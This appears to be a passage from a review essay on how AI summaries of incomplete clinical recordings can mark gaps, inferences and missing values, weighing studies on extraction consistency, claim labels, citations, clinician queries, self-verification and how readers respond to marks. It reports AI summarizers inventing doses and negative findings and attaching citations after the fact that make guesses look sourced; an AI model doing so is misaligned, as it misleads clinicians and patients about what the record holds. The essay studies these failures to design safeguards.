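A model can simply mark each item on a fixed list as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how stable these values are. Murin had a small and a larger version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extract the same 17 items, such as cognitive impairment and acute kidney injury, from 1,500 hospital discharge summaries with each of three prompts. One prompt described the task in prose, one told the model to quote evidence before answering, and one asked a separate question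 about each item. Murin set randomness to zero for both models.

Most values were "not documented", so two runs could agree often by chance. Murin therefore used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of notes on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two prompts each give "not documented" for 90% of notes and "no" for the rest, they will agree on 82% by chance. Agreement on 94% then gives a kappa of only 0.67. These are Murin's typical values:

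| What changed | Three values | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, small model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Prompt, larger model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Model, same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

In a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, and differed mainly on whether it was recorded as absent or just not mentioned in the summary.

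Merging two categories tends to raise agreement, so the last column partly reflects an easier task. Murin also had no correct answers to compare with, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Still, if a value changes when an engineer rewords the prompt or the vendor updates the model, a doctor shouldn't rely on it to tell whether a patient denied something or the record doesn't mention it.

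With the larger model, the prompts agreed more on some items and less on others. Kappa rose by 42 points for cognitive impairment but fell by 30 for referral to cardiac rehabilitation. On another item, mental status, the prompt with separate questions often gave "intact" where the quotation prompt gave "not documented", the same mistake as treating a missing test result as normal.

Asking for quotations didn't clearly help. Agreement between the two models was 0.39 with that prompt, compared with 0.32 for the prose and 0.43 for the separate questions. However, the model could paraphrase instead of quoting exactly. A stricter version, in which "no" requires an exact quotation containing a denial, might do better. Vera Zúñiga's method for risk scores, which also used three values, asked for exact quotations and did very well, but it was tested on clean synthetic notes.

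Murin suggests moving the question of whether something is documented into a separate field. Nobody has tested this on the discharge summaries, but the cough call shows how it could work with HL7's codes:

| Item | Value | Status | Reason if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | No | Observed: "no fever" | |
| Medicine | Lisinopril | Observed: "I take lisinopril" | |
| Reason for lisinopril | Probably high blood pressure | Inferred from the drug | |
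| Dose | | Unrecorded | Unknown |
| Allergies | | Unrecorded | Unknown |
| Chest sounds | | Unrecorded | Not performed |
| Chest X-ray | Advised | Observed: "You should have a chest X-ray" | |
| X-ray result | | Unrecorded | Temporarily unknown |

The form records X-ray advice separately from X-ray results, which makes it harder to misreport an advised X-ray as one that was performed. Listening to the chest can safely be marked "not performed" only because this was a telephone call.

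### Labels on single claims

Fields work for items that are known in advance, while free text needs a label on each claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a record that accompanies an AI answer and links its claims to evidence. If a measurement is unavailable, the record must leave it empty and give a reason, rather than fill in zero or a default value.

In one version of the specification, code assigns the labels from scores. For example, a claim is "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05, and "uncertain" if it meets none of the other rules. The model that wrote the claim doesn't choose the label, but the system's stated confidence can still affect it. A claim becomes "probable" if its evidence score is at least 0.35 and its stated confidence is at least 0.45. If a claim has an evidence score of 0.40 and meets no other rule, raising its stated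 confidence from 0.40 to 0.45 changes the label from "uncertain" to "probable", although the evidence is the same.

The labels also can't be more accurate than the scores they are based on. Ozturk and Aydiner tested a score that measures how many words a claim shares with its evidence. Claims that the evidence contradicted averaged 0.890, while claims it supported averaged 0.780. Claims that the evidence didn't address scored higher than contradicted claims in 0.8% of pairs, against a target of 65%. A contradiction often repeats a sentence with one number or word changed, so "the caller has a fever" shares more words with the cough call than "the caller is allergic to penicillin" does.

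A separate detector looked for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test, but did much worse on answers from a live system:

| Detector looked for | Invented answers caught | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 19 of 59 | 34 of 137 |
| Contradictions or silence | 33 of 59 | 46 of 137 |

Even the better version missed almost half of the invented answers, and it flagged more clean answers than invented ones. The company's software also broke the rule about missing values by leaving four fields empty, with no reason given, in one record from actual use. Ozturk and Aydiner are affiliated with the company that develops the software, and they deserve credit for publishing these failures.

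They also found that in 221 test cases the software selected a passage containing the answer, but in 118 of them it cut that text before it reached the model. After a repair, the text reached the model in all 221. If a model had written "not recorded" in those 118 cases, it would have been wrong about the record, even though the answer was missing from its input. Software that shortens a long chart should therefore log what it left out, or the summary will report gaps that don't exist.

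Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledization*, add a useful step before the check for evidence, which is to ask whether this kind of observation could ever establish the claim. Let $P(\cdot\mid x)$ be the probabilities of the possible observations when the true situation is $x$. A claim $c$ passes only if

$$P(\cdot\mid x)=P(\cdot\mid x')\ \Rightarrow\ c(x)=c(x')$$

for every pair of situations. In other words, if two situations would look the same to the observer, the claim must have the same value in both.

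For the cough call, we assume that a telephone carries nothing a stethoscope would detect. The method therefore rejects "chest clear" because the call couldn't have captured the evidence for it, although the claim could still be true. "10 mg" is unresolved because the caller could have mentioned a dose, but nothing in this recording supports one. The call does support "takes lisinopril", so the method can certify it. Only general knowledge about the drug supports "high blood pressure". The method records such outside support separately and never counts it as observation.

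Jiao and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated sensor data. A better method for identifying sources reduced the share of accepted claims credited to the wrong source from 17.4% to 1.5%. They also created 7,500 claims that the observations couldn't establish. Of these, 1,331 had strong apparent support, and the method still rejected all of them. But it linked only 17.3% of proposed claims to exactly the right objects. In another test, the check for support passed every claim, so about 55% of accepted claims lacked support whether or not the check was on. Studies with real data didn't establish a practical benefit, and none of the tests involved summaries.

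A summarizer that assigns its own labels can invent a dose and label it "observed". The quotation check proposed earlier for a checklist of topics could help prevent this. Code would accept "observed" only with a matching quotation, and "inferred" only with the observation that the inference rests on. The results above suggest that judging whether a quotation supports its claim would be the hard part.

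### Source citations

Many products link each claim to a line of the transcript. This works well for observed claims, because a doctor who doubts "no fever" can read or hear the caller's words. It works less well for inferences. "Hypertension" with a link to "I take lisinopril" can look like a verified fact unless the note also shows that the diagnosis was inferred from that line. "Chest X-ray performed" could link to the nurse's advice to get one, and a doctor who didn't open the link wouldn't notice the error.

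The statement "Allergies not discussed" rests on the whole transcript, not on a line that the summary could link to. A citation can only show which part the software searched, such as "0:00 to the end of the recording", and the doctor would have to go through all of it to confirm that allergies weren't discussed.

A citation also doesn't show how the model arrived at a claim. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research in which up to 57% of citations were added to justify what the model had already written and didn't reflect where the claim came from. Such a citation may still support the claim, so it can help a reader check it. But a model could write "lisinopril 10 mg" because 10 mg is a common dose, then cite a sentence that mentions lisinopril without a dose, which would make the dose appear to come from the record.

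### Placeholders and questions to the author

If someone who was present is still available, the software can prompt them to fill the gap. Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-worn camera audio, leaves bracketed placeholders for missing details, and officers have to deal with these before submitting a report. A placeholder is hard to mistake for a fact, but an officer can delete one without filling it in, leaving the gap unmarked.

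The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. Without them, nobody could tell later which words the software had written and which the officer had added, or whether there had been a placeholder. This matters because the officer fills in a placeholder from memory, while the software writes the text around it from a recording that others can play back.

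Questions can work better than placeholders if they concentrate on what matters. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, first examined why AI-drafted notes on 3,000 real primary-care visits lacked facts that were in the final notes. A model assigned the causes:

| Why the fact was missing | Share |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% |
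| It was something the clinician saw or examined but didn't say aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the draft left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| Other, including everyday wording and transcription errors | 9.0% |

Only about one in seven of the missing facts was an omission from the transcript. Asking the clinician a short question could plausibly recover about 47% of all the missing facts, including most of those that nobody said aloud.

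Cohen and colleagues then built a loop in which a model drafts a note, asks one question of at most 20 words, gets an answer of at most five words, and updates the note. On the real visits, one question raised the share of expected facts in the note from 46.9% to 48.2%, and five raised it to 48.8%, recovering less than 4% of the missing facts. Five questions improved diagnosis codes more, raising the score from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100, because one answer can determine a code but adds only one fact to a long note.

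In 9% of 21,309 exchanges, the model's question made the output worse. Often the model had asked about something already settled, or had rewritten the note although the answer contained nothing new. A program could prevent much of this by leaving the draft unchanged when the answer is "no" or "I don't know". For notes, questions with yes/no or single-fact answers produced almost all of the gain, so the clinician wouldn't need to answer complicated ones.

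A model with access to the final note stood in for the clinician, so the gains would probably be smaller with a busy doctor who forgets or ignores questions. The same model also wrote the drafts, the questions and the evaluations. All the researchers worked at Amazon.

Here is the cough call with placeholders and questions:

> Caller reports three days of cough and no fever. Takes lisinopril [dose not in recording], probably for high blood pressure [inferred]. Allergies: [not in recording]. Nurse advised a chest X-ray. [Recording ends here.]
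>
> Questions for the nurse:
> What dose of lisinopril does the caller take?
> Did you ask about allergies, and what did the caller say?
> Did you give any advice after the recording stopped?

The questions don't suggest an answer. A tired nurse might say yes to "Is the dose 10 mg?", and the guess would then appear in the note with the nurse as its source. Cohen and colleagues similarly instructed the model never to introduce a drug, test or value that wasn't in the transcript or the draft. If the nurse answers from memory, the note should mark that, for example "20 mg (nurse's recollection)".

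### Checking the draft against the source

Software can also check and revise a finished draft before anybody reads it. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested this on 250 synthetic consultations in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*. A judge model split each note into claims and checked whether the transcript supported them, whether important facts were missing, and whether the sections were consistent. If a note failed, the judge's comments went back to the model that wrote it.

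Up to five rounds of revision raised the share of notes that passed from 26.8% to 83.2% for a small model running on a local computer. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, up to three rounds raised it from 74.8% to 98.4%. Revision also cut the small model's critical hallucinations from 26 to 6. The software replaced only the sections with problems, because the small model tended to damage good sections when it rewrote a whole note. Cohen and colleagues' loop had a similar problem with unnecessary rewrites.

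These pass rates measure how well the notes met the standard of the judge whose comments guided the revisions. No clinician checked the result. The standard is also unusual, since only 32.4% of the human-style reference notes supplied with the consultations passed, mostly because they left out facts the judge required.

The bigger problem for incomplete recordings is that the check's accuracy score doesn't count unsupported claims that the researchers regard as ordinary documentation habits. These include pertinent negatives, which are statements that a relevant symptom or finding was absent. If nobody mentioned chest pain, an invented "no chest pain" could pass unless the judge rated it as critical. Developers who use this method for partial records should count every invented negative as an error.

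The study also found, incidentally, that GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 3.44 placeholders per note, such as "Past Medical History: Not documented", while the small model, given the same instructions, wrote none. The researchers had trained the small model on 9,250 existing notes, and it copied the headings in those notes instead of using the ones in the prompt. It probably also learned from them to leave gaps unmarked. A hospital that trains a summarizer on its old notes could lose the marks without noticing.

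The placeholders seem to have raised GPT-4.1's completeness score, so this judge gave credit for marked gaps, unlike most of the faithfulness scores discussed earlier. Checking a note with GPT-4.1 costs about 11 cents, 91% of the total cost. A typical note took about one minute with GPT-4.1 and almost three with the small model.

### Comparing the options

None of these studies copied a marked note into another document or summarized it a second time, so the last column below is inferred from where each mark is kept.

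| Option | Test results | Effort | After copying or a second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the gap | One instruction almost stopped gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot; the marks themselves weren't tested | One more line to read | Survives copying, but a second summary can drop or distort it |
| Yes, no, not documented | Unstable between "no" and "not documented" (Murin) | Low once somebody has chosen the items | Survives as data; an empty field may vanish from text |
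| Label on each claim | Automatic scores missed many invented answers (Ozturk and Aydiner) | High, because each claim needs evidence | Easily separated from the claim |
| Source citation | Often added after the fact, in research cited by Ozturk and Aydiner | A click for each claim the reader checks | The link may not work outside the original system |
| Placeholder or question | Small gain for notes, with a simulated clinician (Cohen and colleagues) | Interrupts the author | An answer becomes ordinary text, and a deleted placeholder becomes silence |
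| Check and revise | Many more notes satisfied the judge (Fatehi and colleagues) | Mostly computing cost | Leaves no mark unless the software adds one |

The separate documentation field, the labels that need a matching quotation, and the use of HL7's codes by a summarizer are design proposals. They address errors seen in the tests, but nobody has shown that they prevent those errors in summaries of partial recordings.

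Editors of inscriptions have already had to adapt their marks to different media. InsAph's *Epigraphic conventions*, written for an online edition, explains that dots under uncertain letters can cause problems on a screen, so the editors show these letters in green and use dots only in the print-friendly version. An edition can do this if its file stores "uncertain" separately from how each medium displays it. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* similarly attaches the reason a medical value is missing to the place where the value would have been, so a program that copies the data can copy the reason too.

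Colours, links and hidden fields may disappear when somebody pastes a note into an email or referral letter as plain text, but a sentence such as "The recording does not cover allergies" will remain. If another model then summarizes the letter, it might shorten that sentence to "no allergies recorded", which the next reader might take to mean "no allergies". A summarizer should therefore store each claim's status as data and also write the important gaps as full sentences, worded so that shortening them is unlikely to turn them into denials. For example, "Ask about allergies before prescribing" is harder to misread than "allergies: none recorded".

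## What do readers do with the marks?

A mark is useful only if readers notice and act on it. In experiments, people reviewing AI drafts missed most of the errors, and telling them that AI wrote the text helped little. A warning about a specific claim helped much more if it was in the right place. These experiments used patient messages, films of a road accident and a puzzle, so applying their results to marked notes on incomplete recordings is an inference.

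### Reviewing a draft without marks

Psychologists call people's tendency to overlook missing information *omission neglect*. A doctor could easily overlook allergies when reading the summary of the cough call that doesn't mention them, because nothing in the text would bring them to mind.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these problems, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

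Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each flawed draft, but they sent only 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Some physicians must therefore have edited a draft and left the problem in it, so a hospital can't take edits as proof of careful checking.

The test was small, and the two-thirds figure combines errors with omissions, so it doesn't show which are harder to notice. In the Stanford trial described earlier, physicians reported many more omissions than inventions, but they had treated the patients themselves and could remember what the notes left out, unlike a doctor who wasn't on the cough call.

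### How a draft can change a reviewer's memory

Reading a wrong draft can affect what a witness remembers, so the nurse may not be the ideal person to check the note, despite having been on the call. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied this effect with two 25-second animated films of a car hitting a pedestrian. The films were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield sign.

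The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual summaries of each film, five times per model. *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% added something that wasn't in the film, such as extra pedestrians. Twenty summaries of two short films are too few to establish a general error rate, but leaving out the collision is a serious failure on such a simple task.

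*Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian-language article, gives the fullest account of the memory experiment. First, 360 American adults each watched one of the films. A day or two later, 331 of them read a summary of it and answered questions about the film itself. The analysis covers the 328 who passed attention checks. Some of the summaries named the right sign and others named the wrong one. All the summaries came from ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted the wrong sign.

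When asked to choose between the two signs, 83.6% of people with an accurate summary chose correctly, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand.

The 44.8% isn't clearly different from 50% if about half the participants were in that group, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss. The comparison group had just read the right answer, so the 39-point gap combines the harm done by a wrong summary with the help given by a right one. The test can't show whether people's memories had changed or whether they trusted the text over a vague memory, but the result would be the same for a nurse signing a note.

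Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes an earlier American experiment with a similar result. When an AI added small falsehoods to a conversation, people formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. According to a column in the Deccan Herald, people who received misleading summaries or chats were also less confident about the true information they recalled.

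A missing detail may do less damage to a witness's memory than a wrong one. None of the summaries in the sign experiment mentioned the time of day, but 96.6% of participants remembered that the accident happened in daylight. This was an easy question, and the researchers didn't test whether a summary that leaves out the collision makes people forget it. Still, the result suggests that in the cough call, the software should ask the nurse about the gaps before showing a draft, or leave them open in the draft, because a nurse who has already read "no known allergies" may sincerely remember asking about allergies even if the question never came up.

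### Warnings about the whole text

The simplest mark is a label stating that AI wrote the summary. Sim and colleagues told some participants this and told others that a professional transcriber had written it. Among participants who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those told it was AI and 43.4% of those told it was a transcriber still answered correctly. The difference was not statistically significant. With about 80 people in each group, the 95% interval for the label's effect would run from roughly 12 points worse to 18 points better. The label may help somewhat, but even 18 points would make up less than half of the 39-point gap.

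*First Impressions* (2026) gives a possible reason why general warnings have so little effect. Its participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Such readers already believe they shouldn't trust AI, so a warning not to trust it gives them no new information. The researchers suggest prompting people to reflect on how the summary has affected their decision.

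A banner such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" on the cough call summary would apply equally to the fever the caller denied and to the invented dose. The doctor would still have to work out which statements to check.

### Hedges on specific claims

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested warnings about single actions. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person told an AI which pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not what the AI had placed, and the AI could see the pieces but not the pattern. In a typical misunderstanding, the person said "the pink piece" when more than one piece matched.

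In the experiment, 210 adults in the UK read these exchanges from the instructing person's position. After each placement, they chose whether to accept it, change it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Each saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version. The AI had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time, so accepting every placement was a poor strategy.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
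|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones. Adding an exact description significantly reduced their acceptance of wrong placements without making the AI sound less confident. The description helped because participants knew which piece the instruction meant and could notice a mismatch. Similarly, a nurse can check an exact statement such as "Nurse advised a chest X-ray" against their memory of the call. A doctor who wasn't on the call can't do that, so they depend more on a mark.

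In the third version, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put hedges only on those. No real product could do this. In the fourth, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's own beliefs about the right piece were spread widely enough over the candidates. These figures compare how often people accepted the same placements with and without each kind of hedge:

| Placements | Without hedges | With hedges | Statistically significant? |
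|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by the researchers | 59% | 34% | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Right, never hedged by the researchers | 79% | 74% | No |
| Wrong, hedged because the AI was unsure | 57% | 41% | No (p = 0.22) |
| Right, hedged because the AI was unsure | 87% | 49% | Not tested separately |

So only the researchers' perfectly placed hedges clearly helped. The large drop from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 correct placements that were flagged because of the AI's uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, people were significantly worse at telling correct placements from wrong ones with the AI's hedges than with the researchers'.

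The AI's hedges did little to single out wrong placements because its uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements in the study. Its stated beliefs were no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones in this study, although they did somewhat better on the full set of recordings. A summarizer whose uncertainty tracked its errors more closely might therefore get a better result.

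Whether poorly placed hedges are worth having depends on how often the AI is right. Taking the first table's averages at face value, the AI's hedges lowered acceptance of right placements by 18.5 points and of wrong ones by 6.9. If $a$ is the share of placements that are right, hedging 100 placements would lead doctors to accept $18.5a$ fewer right ones and $6.9(1-a)$ fewer wrong ones. That is about seven fewer right and four fewer wrong at 36% accuracy, and about 17 fewer right and less than one fewer wrong at 90%. This is only an illustration, since neither change was statistically significant and a more accurate AI would probably hedge differently. A doctor who doesn't accept a correct claim may also lose only the time it takes to check it.

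Participants noticed the hedges. Their rating of how confident the AI sounded fell from 86.5 to 36.3 out of 100 on the placements that the researchers hedged, but they still accepted a third of those placements. An important gap may therefore need more than a mark. For example, if a note contains "allergies not in recording", the prescribing software could require the doctor to answer a question about allergies before prescribing a drug.

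The reader also needs a way to resolve the doubt. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people used an AI's confidence scores sensibly but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The doctor in the cough call, however, can phone the caller and ask about allergies.

### Inferences and missing information

Unlike the hedges in the puzzle, "allergies not in recording" is a statement about the transcript, so software can check it by searching for the topic. Such marks could be placed much more accurately than hedges based on a model's confidence. But if a summarizer often marks details as missing when the caller gave them, its marks will have the same weakness as the AI's hedges in the puzzle.

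Readers need to respond differently to an inference and a gap. A doctor who reads "probably for high blood pressure (inferred)" should check the chart for another reason, such as heart failure. If the doctor reads "dose not in recording", somebody has to find the dose. If the same symbol, such as a question mark, were used for both, the doctor would have to work out which was meant.

Separate marks may still not be worth the effort of learning them. None of these experiments tested this, because none gave readers one mark for inferences and another for missing information. Researchers could show doctors the same notes with no marks, one mark for both, or two different marks, and ask what they would do next. They could measure whether the doctors checked the inference, whether they asked about the missing information, and how long this took. A day later, they could test whether the doctors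 remembered the inference as something the caller had said.

### How many marks are too many?

Marking gaps may cause readers to stop paying attention. A note on a short call could list dozens of things that nobody mentioned, and a doctor who has to read past them might prefer a note that leaves them out. The puzzle can't show how serious this problem is, because the typical participant finished in about 24 minutes, while a doctor might see marked notes every day for years.

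Even a harmless mark has a cost if it draws attention away from the others. Suppose a doctor reads each mark with probability $r_n$ when a note contains $n$ of them. If the existing marks are worth $V$ in total when read, and a new one is worth $v$, adding it helps only if

$$r_{n+1}(V+v)>r_nV,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{v}{V}>\frac{r_n}{r_{n+1}}-1$$

Suppose the doctor reads 90% of the marks when there are three, and adding a fourth lowers this to 85%. The fourth mark must then be at least 6% as useful as the first three together to justify including it. If adding twelve marks to the original three lowered the rate to 40%, the twelve would have to be at least 1.25 times as useful as the three. A mark saying that an irrelevant detail, such as the caller's shoe size, wasn't recorded would not be useful enough to include. These rates are invented, and somebody would have to measure the real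 ones.

False marks probably do more harm than trivial ones. Poelitz and colleagues cite a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A doctor who reads "dose not in recording" and then finds the dose in the recording may reasonably ignore the next such mark.

The best reply to the objection is that a summary can be as selective as Vera Zúñiga's risk-score method and mark only the gaps that could change a decision. That should keep most notes short, but a summarizer often doesn't know what the reader is about to decide. The doctor may prescribe an antibiotic, while the caller's daughter may only want to know whether to arrange a lift to the X-ray appointment. Software that stores the gaps as data could show each one when it becomes relevant, for example by displaying the missing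 allergy status when the doctor opens the prescribing screen.

Marking only some statements could also make the rest of the note look more complete than it is. The puzzle results on this are mixed. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong placements (62% compared with 56%), though this difference could easily be chance. When the hedges came from the researchers, people accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong placements (37% compared with 51%), perhaps because the accurate warnings made them more careful in general.

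A sentence about the limits of the record can reduce this risk without listing every gap. For the cough call, two lines might be enough for a doctor considering an antibiotic:

> The recording does not cover allergies, so the prescriber needs to ask about them before prescribing.
> The recording stops after the X-ray advice, so anything said later is missing from this note.
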